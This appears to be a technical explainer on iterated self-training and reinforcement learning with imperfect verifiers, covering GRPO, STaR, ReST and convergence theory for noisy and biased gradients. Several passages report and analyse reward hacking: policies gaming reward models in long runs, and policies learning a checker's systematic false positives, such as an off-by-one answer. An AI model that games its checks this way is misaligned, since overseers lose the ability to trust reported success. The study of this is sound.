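# Iterated self-training with an imperfect verifier: when errors average out and when the policy learns them

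## What is iterated self-training, and what would it mean for it to converge?

Iterated self-training is a way to improve a language model by repeatedly training it on its own outputs. The model answers a batch of prompts, an automatic check scores the answers, an optimizer adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the adjusted model answers the next batch. Developers apply the method after a model's initial, much larger training on text. They use it mostly for tasks with an inexpensive check: mathematics problems with a known answer, programs that must pass a suite of tests, and, more recently, open-ended questions that a second model grades. Worked solutions from human experts are slow and expensive to produce, but a model can generate millions of attempts, and if the check is good enough, developers can train on the successful ones instead.

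*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines the wider family of such methods by two properties, autonomy and continuity. Autonomy means the loop runs without ongoing human annotation or correction, and continuity means each round builds on what the last one produced. The definition allows outside components such as teacher models and automatic graders, provided nobody has to step in once the loop is running. The grader's accuracy therefore matters a lot, because no person is there to notice its mistakes.

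The *overseer* is the person or process whose judgement, given enough time and information, defines what the model should do. For a mathematics problem, this might be a mathematician who reads the whole solution. The *verifier* is the more practical check that training uses in place of the overseer, such as a program that compares the last number in the solution with an answer key. The *policy* is the model under training, treated as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt, so it may well produce eight different answers if given the same prompt eight times.

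### One round, on one problem

*B-STAR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) breaks a round into three steps: generate several candidate outputs for each prompt, score them, and update the policy on the result. Take the prompt "What is 123 × 456?", whose answer is 56,088. Suppose we sample the policy eight times and, after writing out some reasoning, it gives these answers: 56088, 56,088 (with a comma), 56087, 55988, 56188, 57088, 49200 and 6888. The first two are right. The last two are partial products that the policy did not add together. A perfect verifier accepts the two right outputs and rejects the other six.

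The simplest update, usually called rejection fine-tuning, discards the six failures and fine-tunes the model on the two successes. It adjusts the model's parameters to make those two texts, including their reasoning, more probable. The failures affect the model only indirectly. Because probabilities must sum to one, making the accepted texts more probable makes other texts less probable overall.

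The alternative is reinforcement learning, which treats the verdicts as rewards and also learns from the failures. The most common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO compares each output with the others that the policy gave to the same prompt. If the $G$ outputs in a group earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, then output $i$ has the *advantage*

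$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

In the example the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct output gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The optimizer then makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and outputs with negative advantages less likely. In the version that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives, each output contributes

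$$\min\big(w_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i \mid q)},$$

where $q$ is the prompt, $o_i$ the output, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ the policy that generated it and $\pi_\theta$ the policy being updated. The clipping removes the incentive to move an output's probability very far on the strength of one batch. The last term penalizes drift from a reference policy, though the reference need not stay put: DeepSeek swapped in the latest policy every 400 steps.

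The formula gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output the same advantage, so a correct answer with a botched line in the middle has that line reinforced along with the rest. If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, the rewards are identical and the group provides no comparison. *ThinkPrior* (2026) calls these "silent groups", and DAPO, a variant of the algorithm, discards them and generates more until the batch is full. Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to lopsided groups, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book-length guide to these methods, points out. A single correct answer among eight has an advantage of +2.65, and a single wrong one has −2.65. If the verdict on that one output is mistaken, the error carries the same weight.

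The two kinds of update are similar in that both multiply the learning signal from each output by a number, which is one or zero in rejection fine-tuning and can be negative in GRPO. Zeng and colleagues add that when the rounds are short and the optimizer keeps its state between them, iterated fine-tuning essentially becomes online reinforcement learning, meaning training on data the current policy has just produced.

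### From a referee to a grader

The loop began in board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration, a method for training a neural network to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The network, or "apprentice", plays against itself to produce positions. A slow tree search, the "expert", finds a better move in each position by simulating many continuations. The apprentice trains to imitate those moves, then guides the next search, which makes the expert stronger. The search could find much better moves than the network would have chosen alone, and the network generalized from them to positions the search had never examined. The rules of Hex determine who has won, so the verifier in this loop could not make mistakes.

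*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to language models and replaced the referee with an answer key. The procedure starts with about ten worked examples. The model uses them as a pattern to write a rationale (step-by-step reasoning) and an answer for every question in a data set. The procedure keeps the rationales that end in the right answer, fine-tunes on them, and repeats until performance levels off. Each round of fine-tuning starts again from the original pretrained model, to avoid overfitting. The previous round still influences the new model, which learns from texts the previous model wrote.

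Zelikman and colleagues saw that the bare loop runs dry: a question the model never answers correctly contributes nothing to training. Their remedy was "rationalization". For each failed question the model sees the correct answer as a hint and writes a rationale leading to it, and the training data then include that rationale with the hint removed. They also wrote the method down as an approximation to a policy gradient, the basic quantity in reinforcement learning:

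$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\, \nabla \log p(\hat y_i, \hat r_i \mid x_i)\big].$$

Here $\hat r_i$ is the rationale, $\hat y_i$ the model's answer and $y_i$ the key. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ filters rationales based only on whether the answer matches the key. The method therefore relies on an assumption, stated by Zelikman and colleagues, that rationales leading to right answers are better than those leading to wrong ones. This is probably true on average, but it is false for some individual rationales, more often on multiple-choice questions, where a guess can be correct.

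*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) replaced the answer key with a reward model, a neural network trained on human preferences. It worked on machine translation, where no single answer is correct. Each pass of ReST's outer loop starts with a *Grow* step, in which the current policy generates many translations per source sentence and the algorithm pools them with the original human data. The inner loop repeats an *Improve* step, which keeps the translations the reward model scores above a threshold and fine-tunes the policy on them. The threshold rises with each Improve step, through the sequence 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, on a scale where the best score is 1. ReST runs several Improve steps on the same pool because generating translations takes the most compute. Scores from this same reward model rose with each Improve step,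 and rose again on the two data sets with a reported second Grow step.

*Beyond Human Data* (2023) presents a simplified version, ReST-EM, with one Generate step and one Improve step per iteration. It derives the loop from expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between two optimizations, and shows that the alternation never lowers a bound on the objective. This guarantee applies to exact steps, and the objective contains whatever reward the loop is using, so if the reward is wrong, the procedure steadily improves the wrong objective.

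### Current practice

Most work on reasoning models now uses the reward form, under the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *PaperGym* (2026) calls it the dominant approach to post-training for reasoning, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, says it underpins most open reasoning models. GRPO is one of several algorithms in use, but *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the others among its baselines share the same core structure.

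DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason through reinforcement learning alone, over 10,400 steps. Each step used 16 outputs for each of 32 questions, or 512 outputs in all. DeepSeek generated the outputs in blocks of 8,192 and split each block into 16 steps. If each block counts as one round of generating, verifying and retraining, the run had about 650 rounds, compared with the three to five that Zeng and colleagues report as typical for iterated fine-tuning. The verifier used rules to match the boxed answer or ran the program on test cases.

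DeepSeek-R1 was trained in a longer pipeline that used both forms of the loop: reinforcement learning, then rejection sampling and fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning again. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen policies game them in long runs. It had no rule for checking answers to general questions, so it used reward models there. It limited these imperfect verifiers to the final 400 of the last stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that more steps could lead to the same gaming.

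Experiments from autumn 2026 follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. In *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), each step uses 16 prompts and eight outputs per prompt, and an output earns a reward of 1 if its extracted answer matches the key. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also draws eight outputs per prompt but trains on medical questions, where a judging model decides whether an answer meets each item on a weighted checklist. *ReST-RL* (2025) is a hybrid in which each round starts from the previous round's model, filters the training data by reward, and then applies GRPO.

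These settings keep the number of outputs per step fixed throughout. Whether that is a mistake depends on what a larger sample would improve, and the terminology makes this harder to determine.

### Two things that "growing batch" can mean

In reinforcement learning, the phrase "growing batch" goes back to work on batch methods, which Sascha Lange, Thomas Gabel and Martin Riedmiller surveyed in 2012. A learner collects experience with its current policy, adds it to a stored data set, refits the policy on that set, and repeats, so the data set grows between fits. The online version of expert iteration also does this, training the apprentice at each iteration on the combined data from all iterations so far. Gulcehre and colleagues describe ReST as growing-batch reinforcement learning too, but it matches the description less closely, because each Grow step adds fresh samples to the original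 human data and leaves out the samples from the previous Grow step. Within a Grow step, the training set shrinks as the threshold rises, because fewer translations clear it.

In optimization the growing thing is the sample behind a single step. Friedlander and Schmidt (2011), in *Hybrid Deterministic-Stochastic Methods for Data Fitting*, consider fitting a model to a very large number of measurements. The exact gradient, the direction of steepest change in the total misfit, requires a pass through all of them. A cheap estimate uses a few. They write each update as

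$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha_k g_k, \qquad g_k = \nabla f(x_k) + e_k,$$

where $f$ is the misfit, $\alpha_k$ the step size and $e_k$ the error from having looked at only some of the measurements. Their method starts with small samples, which make fast early progress, and enlarges them as it goes, so that $e_k$ shrinks and the late steps are nearly exact. A rule for enlarging the sample in this way is a *growing-batch schedule*.

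The amount of data a run stores and the number of samples it uses per step can vary independently. Storing ten million old outputs does not reduce the noise in a step that draws only 128 of them, and most of those outputs came from policies that training has since replaced. A run could also double its sample at every step and store nothing. Convergence results for growing batches in optimization concern $e_k$, and they apply to a method like ReST only to the extent that its larger data set makes individual updates more exact.

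### Three places a run could end up

A run has converged when further rounds no longer move the policy in any consistent direction. That leaves open what it has converged to, and there are three candidates. Write $r^*(x,y)$ for the overseer's verdict on output $y$ to prompt $x$, 1 for approval and 0 otherwise. Write $v(x,y)$ for the probability that the verifier accepts the same output, and $\tilde r_i$ for the verdict it actually returned on the $i$-th of $n$ sampled outputs. Then a policy $\pi$ has three scores:

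$$O(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[r^*(x,y)], \qquad V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[v(x,y)], \qquad \hat V_n(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x_i)}\,\tilde r_i.$$

$O$ is how often the overseer would approve. $V$ is how often the verifier would accept, averaged over every prompt and every output the policy might produce. $\hat V_n$ is a round's estimate of $V$ from its own sample, using a ratio to correct for the outputs having come from the old policy. Each score has its own best policy. The overseer wants the policy that maximizes $O$, but the training loop has access only to $\hat V_n$.

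$\hat V_n$ differs from $V$ because of sampling noise. If a policy has a true 25% chance of getting the multiplication right, eight samples will contain no correct answers about 10% of the time and four or more about 11% of the time, and these outcomes lead to different updates. The standard error of the measured success rate is 0.15 with eight samples and 0.015 with 800, because the variance is inversely proportional to the sample size. $\hat V_n$ is also a poor target to maximize fully, because for a single prompt the policy that does so recites one of the accepted texts word for word. GRPO avoids this by taking limited steps and then drawing new samples, so its target varies randomly from round to round.

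A verifier error is a disagreement between $V$ and $O$. A *false positive* is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct one that it rejects. Verifiers differ in which error they make more often. On MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report a rule-based checker with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, and a language-model verifier with 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. What counts as an error also depends on what the overseer wants. If the overseer wants valid reasoning, accepting a right answer from a flawed derivation is a false positive, and the filter in STaR accepts all such answers.

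The more important distinction is between random and systematic errors. The probability of a *random* error depends only on whether the output is correct. If a grading server loses one result in twenty, regardless of the answer, and records a zero, correct outputs have a 5% false-negative rate that the policy cannot change. A *systematic* error depends on features of the prompt or the output, so it recurs whenever those features do. For example, a string matcher that rejects "0.5" because the key reads "1/2" will always reject it. The training set-up in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* looks for the answer only in the last 300 characters of a response, so a model that gives the right answer once and then continues for a page earns no reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that found a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct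 number is 10,000 or more.

The multiplication problem falls in that range. Suppose a checker had this fault and also stumbled over commas:

| Final answer | Correct? | Advantage, error-free verifier | Advantage, faulty checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56088 | yes | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| 56,088 | yes | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 56087 | no | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| the other five | no | −0.58 each | −0.58 each |

Both verifiers accept two of eight outputs, so the average reward is 25% in either case and gives an engineer no reason to suspect a fault. But the faulty verifier trains the model toward 56087 and away from a correct answer that contains a comma. Drawing 800 samples instead of eight would measure ten times more precisely which outputs the verifier rewards, but it wouldn't correct the fault.

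Comparing the two faults also shows why a pattern matters. If the policy learns to drop commas, that is harmless. It could in principle also learn to give answers that are one off from the true answer, which are false positives, but it would gain nothing over being right. It gains more from other false positives, because their triggers are easier to produce than a correct answer.

Gupta and Joshi cite an idealized analysis in which GRPO raises the probability of success above that of the reference policy. They note that the proof holds for any binary reward, so GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes. More samples bring $\hat V_n$ closer to $V$, and more rounds let the policy increase its reward further. It remains open whether enough of either can close the gap between $V$ and $O$, as one might hope for the server that loses results at random, or whether the policy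 simply learns the verifier's errors when they are systematic.

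## Why does training on a fixed number of samples stall?

The gradient that a self-training run follows is wrong in two ways at once. Suppose the aim is to minimize $f = 1 - O$, the share of outputs the overseer would reject. The optimizer should follow the gradient of $O$, but it has only $\hat V_n$, the verifier's score on a finite sample. Take the recursion from Friedlander and Schmidt again,

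$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha_k\big(\nabla f(x_k) + e_k\big),$$

with $x_k$ now standing for the language model's parameters. The error is then

$$e_k = \underbrace{(\nabla O - \nabla V)}_{\text{verifier error}} + \underbrace{(\nabla V - \nabla \hat V_n)}_{\text{sampling noise}}.$$

With fresh samples from the current policy, the sampling noise averages to zero, and it is the only part that shrinks as $n$ grows.

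Either kind of error can stop a run short of the optimum. Early in training, the true gradient is large, and a modest error hardly changes the direction of a step. Near the optimum, the true gradient shrinks toward zero while the error stays the same size, so eventually the steps are mostly error.

### How high is the floor?

Two properties of $f$ determine where this happens. *Smoothness* with constant $L$ means that the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. *Strong convexity* with constant $\mu$ means that $f$ curves upward in every direction at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $\mu$, so it has a single lowest point $x_*$. If $f$ has second derivatives, its curvature lies between $\mu$ and $L$ everywhere.

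Friedlander and Schmidt fix the step size at $1/L$. Smoothness gives an upper bound on $f$ at any new point $y$:

$$f(y) \le f(x) + \nabla f(x)^T(y-x) + \tfrac{L}{2}\|y-x\|^2.$$

Substitute $x = x_k$ and $y = x_k - \tfrac{1}{L}(\nabla f(x_k) + e_k)$. The terms that multiply the gradient by the error cancel, which leaves

$$f(x_{k+1}) \le f(x_k) - \tfrac{1}{2L}\|\nabla f(x_k)\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2L}\|e_k\|^2.$$

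A step of this size is therefore sure to make progress whenever the error is shorter than the true gradient. Strong convexity links the length of the gradient to the remaining gap: $\|\nabla f(x_k)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\,[f(x_k) - f(x_*)]$. Putting this into the previous line and subtracting $f(x_*)$ from both sides gives their Lemma 2.1:

$$f(x_{k+1}) - f(x_*) \le \Big(1 - \frac{\mu}{L}\Big)\big[f(x_k) - f(x_*)\big] + \frac{1}{2L}\|e_k\|^2.$$

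Each step multiplies the gap by $1 - \mu/L$ and then adds at most the squared error over $2L$. If the expected squared error stays at $B$, repeating the step $k$ times gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_k) - f(x_*)] \le \Big(1-\frac{\mu}{L}\Big)^k \big[f(x_0) - f(x_*)\big] + \frac{B}{2L}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\Big(1-\frac{\mu}{L}\Big)^i.$$

The first term vanishes as $k$ grows. The sum approaches $L/\mu$, so the second term approaches $B/(2\mu)$, and this is the floor.

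With $L = 1$, $\mu = 0.1$, a per-sample variance of 1 and 100 samples per step, $B = 0.01$ and the floor is 0.05. If the gap starts at 1, the bound is 0.38 after 10 steps and 0.055 after 50. Even a million steps at 100 samples each would not bring the bound below 0.05, but using 1,000 samples per step would lower the floor to 0.005.

For $n$ measurements drawn without replacement from a finite set of $M$, Friedlander and Schmidt give the expected squared error as $(1 - n/M)\,S/n$, where $S$ is the variance across measurements. The error reaches zero when the sample includes the whole set ($n = M$). A language model can produce a practically unlimited number of different outputs, so $n/M$ stays near zero and some noise always remains.

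The lemma does not require the errors to average to zero, so it covers a verifier's persistent mistakes as well as sampling noise, but it is much more accurate for persistent mistakes. Suppose the loss is a one-dimensional parabola with curvature 0.1, still with steps of size 1. If the error is +0.1 at every step, the run settles where the true gradient is −0.1, and the gap there is exactly 0.05, which is the value $B/(2\mu)$ gives. If the error is random with mean zero and the same average square, successive errors partly cancel and the expected gap settles at about 0.0026, so the formula overstates it by a factor of 19.

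### Noise and bias respond to different remedies

Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, write the error as a bias, which is fixed at any given point, plus noise with mean zero. In the simplest version of their result, the squared bias is at most $\zeta^2$, the noise variance is at most $\sigma^2$, and the step size $\alpha$ is constant and no larger than $1/L$. After $T$ steps the expected gap is at most

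$$(1-\alpha\mu)^T\,[f(x_0)-f(x_*)] + \frac{\zeta^2}{2\mu} + \frac{\alpha L \sigma^2}{2\mu}.$$

With $\alpha = 1/L$ this agrees with the floor from Lemma 2.1, since $B = \zeta^2 + \sigma^2$. The new information is that the step size multiplies only the noise term. Add a squared bias of 0.01 to the running example and the floor changes as follows:

| Step size | Samples per step | Floor from noise | Floor from bias | Total |
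|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.055 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.055 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.0505 |

Cutting the step size by a factor of ten has the same effect on the floor as multiplying the sample by ten, and both use about the same total number of samples. With a step of 0.1, the gap shrinks by 1% per step instead of 10%, so the run needs about ten times as many steps, but each uses a tenth as many samples as a step with the larger batch. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), a survey, derives this equivalence in general and attributes the practical advantage of larger batches mostly to hardware that can process many samples in parallel.

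Neither change affects the last 0.05. If the bias is a constant vector $b$, the optimizer is in effect minimizing $f(x) + b^Tx$, and it can do so perfectly while still missing the minimum of $f$. Ajalloeian and Stich construct examples in which the bias floor is exact, so no sharper proof could remove it in general. Changing the step size is therefore a useful test of which kind of error is limiting a run.

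Some biases leave no floor, though. If the bias shrinks along with the true gradient and is always smaller than it, the steps still point downhill on average and the run reaches the true optimum, only more slowly. Ajalloeian and Stich give the example of top-$k$ compression, which reduces communication between computers by sending only the largest entries of the gradient. Similarly, a verifier fault that only weakens the learning signal should slow training without leaving a floor, unlike a fault that adds an error independent of the true gradient.

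Their experiments also show how noise can hide a bias. They minimized a ten-dimensional least-squares function with a fixed step of 0.01, adding a constant bias to the gradient in some runs and random noise in others. A small bias changed where the run ended only when there was no noise; otherwise, the noise determined the final error. An engineer may therefore see no harm from a slightly faulty verifier in small, noisy runs until they make the runs more precise.

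### Removing noise without larger samples

The noise floor is proportional to the step size, so an optimizer can lower it by taking smaller steps. In a simple schedule the survey describes, the optimizer keeps the step size fixed until the gap is within twice the noise floor, then halves the step size and continues. In the running example without bias, the first step size brings the bound down to 0.10. Another 22 steps at half the size bring it to 0.05, then 44 at a quarter to 0.025, and 88 at an eighth to 0.0125. Each halving of the gap takes twice as many steps as the one before, so the gap falls roughly as $1/k$.

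Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro gave the classical conditions for such schedules in 1951:

$$\sum_{k=1}^\infty \alpha_k = \infty, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^\infty \alpha_k^2 < \infty.$$

The step sizes must have an infinite sum, or the run might stop making progress before it reaches the optimum. Their squares must have a finite sum so that the accumulated noise stays bounded. Steps proportional to $1/k$ satisfy both conditions, but the constant of proportionality matters a great deal. In a one-variable quadratic example cited in the survey, overestimating the curvature makes the steps so small that the distance to the solution is still more than 0.01 after a billion steps.

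Friedlander and Schmidt note that $1/k$ is the best rate any method can guarantee from noisy gradients of fixed quality. A growing-batch schedule can make the gap fall faster per step, but only by using more samples in each step.

Another approach is to leave the iterates noisy and average them. Boris Polyak and David Ruppert proposed this independently, and Lakshmanan (2026), in *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods*, reviews what followed. Once a run reaches the floor, its parameters scatter around the optimum, and their average

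$$\bar x_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^k x_i$$

is closer to the optimum than a typical member. With suitably decreasing steps, $\sqrt{k}\,(\bar x_k - x_*)$ approaches a normal distribution with the smallest possible variance. The method therefore tolerates larger steps than the bare $1/k$ schedule. In practice people often average only the later iterates, because the early ones come from before the run got anywhere near the optimum.

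If the step size stays constant, the average has a small offset of its own. When the bowl is steeper on one side than the other, the iterates stray further on the shallow side, and averaging does not cancel this. Allmeier and Gast (2024) show in *Computing the Bias of Constant-step Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* that the offset is proportional to the step size, up to a much smaller correction. Running the optimizer at step sizes $\alpha$ and $2\alpha$, then subtracting the second average from twice the first, therefore removes most of the offset. *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) analyses this trick, called Richardson-Romberg extrapolation.

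Decreasing the step size brings the run to the point where the expected update is zero, and averaging estimates that point more precisely. If the gradient is biased, that point is the minimum of a loss shifted by the bias, so none of these methods corrects the verifier's errors.

### What a language model changes

Convex theory describes large training runs somewhat surprisingly well, given that a language model's training objective is not convex and developers usually use Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter, rather than plain gradient descent. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, compared a theoretical bound for convex functions with the loss of a 210-million-parameter model during pretraining. Both stay high while the learning rate (the usual name for the step size) is constant,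 and both drop suddenly when it falls at the end. They then used the theory to choose the learning rate for a new schedule on a smaller model, and it was almost exactly right. They say they cannot explain the match.

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, 2024) pictures the loss as a steep valley with a river along the bottom, rather than as a bowl. At a high learning rate, the parameters bounce between the valley's sides while moving quickly downstream. Lowering the rate stops the bouncing, and progress that was hidden in the loss curve becomes visible. The parameters may therefore still be making progress when the loss plateaus at a constant learning rate. Both papers study pretraining, where the text does not depend on the model, so they are only indirect evidence about self-training.

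Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO, varying the number of prompts per step from 64 to 4,096, with eight outputs per prompt. If noise dominates the measured gradient, its length should fall as the number of prompts to the power −0.5. Between 64 and 1,024 prompts the fitted power was −0.468, and the decline flattened at the largest batches. So in this experiment, the gradient was mostly noise even with several thousand outputs per step, compared with the 512 that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used.

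The model improved anyway. The guarantee applies to steps of size $1/L$ and fails when the error is larger than the gradient; with much smaller steps, noise cancels over many updates while the true gradient accumulates. Li and colleagues also found the expected relationship between batch size and step size. When they raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, the usual rule for Adam, runs with 64 to 1,024 prompts learned about equally fast per output. When they doubled the batch from 128 to 256 prompts without changing the learning rate, the run needed 67% more outputs to reach the same score.

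Steps that are too large can make training collapse instead of just stalling. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that GRPO with a batch size of 64 and a constant learning rate caused "immediate policy collapse" with every method tested. A schedule that gradually raised the rate and then lowered it to 15% of its peak prevented the collapse. This fits the theory only loosely, because a noise floor should produce a plateau. Since the collapse was immediate, the gradual increase may have helped more than the later decay.

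*On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (Suk and Duan, 2025) offers a better account of the collapse. For a single prompt, Suk and Duan show that an update of size $\eta$ changes the log-odds of a correct answer by $\eta\Delta$, with an error of at most $C\eta^2$. Here $\Delta$ measures how well the update lines up with the direction that separates correct outputs from incorrect ones, and $C$ depends on the model's smoothness. The success rate rises if $\eta$ is at most $\Delta/(2C)$. They also construct a case with $\eta$ well above that threshold, in which every update points in the right direction but the success rate still falls at every step, toward zero. Finally, they show that with a fixed learning rate, the success rate can stall below 100% if the updates fade too quickly, even without sampling noise.

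What survives without strong convexity is the inequality from the middle of the derivation, which needed only smoothness. Adding it up over $T$ steps, Ajalloeian and Stich bound the average squared length of the gradient by

$$\frac{2\,[f(x_0) - f_*]}{\alpha T} + \alpha L\sigma^2 + \zeta^2,$$

where $f_*$ is the lowest value of $f$. A smaller step still reduces the noise term and leaves the bias term alone. But the bound is now on the gradient, and a small gradient no longer implies a good policy. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, point out that any policy which always gives the same answer has a gradient of zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. A model that always answers 55988 to the multiplication problem has, by this measure, converged.

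*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) introduced a partial substitute for $\mu$. For one prompt with a fixed list of possible answers and a separate parameter for each, the length of the gradient is at least the gap multiplied by the policy's current probability of giving the best answer. If that probability is one in a thousand, the gradient can be a thousand times smaller than the gap. The probability takes the place of the constant $\mu$, but it depends on what the model can already do and is close to zero on the hardest prompts.

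In the same simplified setting, a fixed sample size need not produce a permanent floor, because sampling noise can shrink during training. The lemma holds $B$ constant, but a policy's sampling noise depends on how varied its outputs are. The variance of a right-or-wrong verdict is 0.19 when the policy succeeds 25% of the time and 0.01 when it succeeds 99% of the time. Mei and colleagues prove that the noise fades as progress slows, so the policy still converges to the best answer with one sample per step and a small constant learning rate. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends this result to any constant learning rate.

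However, real models share parameters across prompts, so noise from unsolved problems can disturb the solved ones. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also amplifies the rare disagreements that remain. I suspect that noise floors in self-training exist but are lower than the textbook formula implies, and that they fall as the model gets better at its prompts.

Bias does not tend to fade in this way. The "best answer" in these theorems is the one with the highest average reward, so if a verifier supplies the rewards, the policy converges to whatever the verifier accepts most often. Without strong convexity, the damage may also have no limit. Ajalloeian and Stich give the example of a function whose slope never exceeds 1, with a bias of −2 added to its gradient. Once the parameter passes 1, the measured gradient is always −1, so every step, whatever its size, moves the parameter further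 from the optimum. A strongly convex function would eventually become steep enough to balance the bias, but this one never does.

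## How fast must the batch grow for sampling noise to vanish?

The noise floor exists because the expected squared error stays at a constant $B$. When the batch grows during a run, each step has its own, smaller bound $B_k$, and the floor falls as training goes on. Noise still limits progress if the batch grows too slowly, but growing it too fast wastes samples on precision that doesn't yet help the optimizer.

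### The slower of two rates

Applying Lemma 2.1 at every step, with an error bound that changes, limits the gap after $k$ steps to

$$\Big(1-\frac{\mu}{L}\Big)^k [f(x_0)-f(x_*)] + \frac{1}{2L}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\Big(1-\frac{\mu}{L}\Big)^{k-1-i} B_i.$$

Every later step multiplies an old error's contribution by $1-\mu/L$, so errors fade at the same speed as the initial gap. Friedlander and Schmidt turn this into a convergence rate in their Theorem 2.2. If $B_k$ does not grow in the long run, then for any small $\epsilon > 0$

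$$f(x_k)-f(x_*) \le \Big(1-\frac{\mu}{L}\Big)^k [f(x_0)-f(x_*)] + O\Big(\max\big\{B_k,\ (1-\tfrac{\mu}{L}+\epsilon)^k\big\}\Big).$$

Theorem 2.3 gives the same bound for the expected gap when $B_k$ limits the expected squared error, which is the relevant case for random samples.

The gap therefore shrinks at the rate of the error bound or of the noiseless method, whichever is slower. In the running example, with $L = 1$ and $\mu = 0.1$, exact gradients remove at least 10% of the gap per step. If $B_k$ shrinks by 5% a step, the guaranteed gap eventually shrinks by 5% a step too. If $B_k$ halves at every step, the guaranteed reduction is still only about 10% a step. Linear convergence means that the gap shrinks by a constant factor per step, so a batch that grows geometrically preserves it.

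Like the lemma, both theorems allow a biased gradient. But a lasting bias keeps $B_k$ above some fixed value, and the theorems then guarantee only that the gap ends up within a constant multiple of that value.

These bounds also allow the gap to rise on some steps. To guarantee that it shrinks by a fraction $\rho$ on every step (in expectation, for random samples), Friedlander and Schmidt require

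$$B_k \le 2L\Big(\frac{\mu}{L}-\rho\Big)\pi_k,$$

where $\pi_k$ is a lower bound on the current gap. With a variance of 1 per sample and $\rho = 0.05$, the batch must be at least 10 divided by the gap: 10 samples when the gap is 1, and 10,000 when it is 0.001. An engineer cannot apply this rule directly, because $\mu$, $L$ and the gap are all unknown in most problems.

### Growth rates in the running example

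Suppose the initial gap is 1, and the batch starts at 100 and grows by 5% at every step. After 100 steps the run has used about 261,000 samples, and iterating the recursion gives a bound of 0.00075 on the gap. Spreading the same samples evenly, at 2,610 per step, gives 0.0019. Taking fewer steps with more samples in each lowers the fixed-batch bound slightly, to 0.00175 at best, with about 80 steps of 3,260 samples.

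The other way to lower the floor is to halve the step size, which uses samples almost as efficiently as growing the batch. With a fixed batch of 100 and repeated halving, the bound reaches 0.00078 after about 282,000 samples. This takes 2,800 steps instead of 100, so growing the batch mostly saves sequential steps.

The growth rate strongly affects how much sampling is needed to bring the bound down to 0.001, as the table shows. The growing batches all start at size 100.

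| Growth per step | Steps | Total samples |
|---|---|---|
| none (best fixed batch, 5,520) | 88 | 486,000 |
| 2% | 209 | 309,000 |
| 5% | 95 | 204,000 |
| 10% | 70 | 789,000 |
| 20% | 67 | 101 million |

Going from 5% to 20% saves 28 steps and uses almost 500 times as many samples.

### Why the total cost still scales as one over the error

Under 5% growth, the bound on the gap settles at about 9.5 divided by the batch size. Halving the gap means doubling the batch, which takes about 14 more steps. Because the batches form a geometric series, the total number of samples is about 21 times the last batch, so it doubles too. Reaching a target gap of $\varepsilon$ therefore requires a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, even though the number of steps grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

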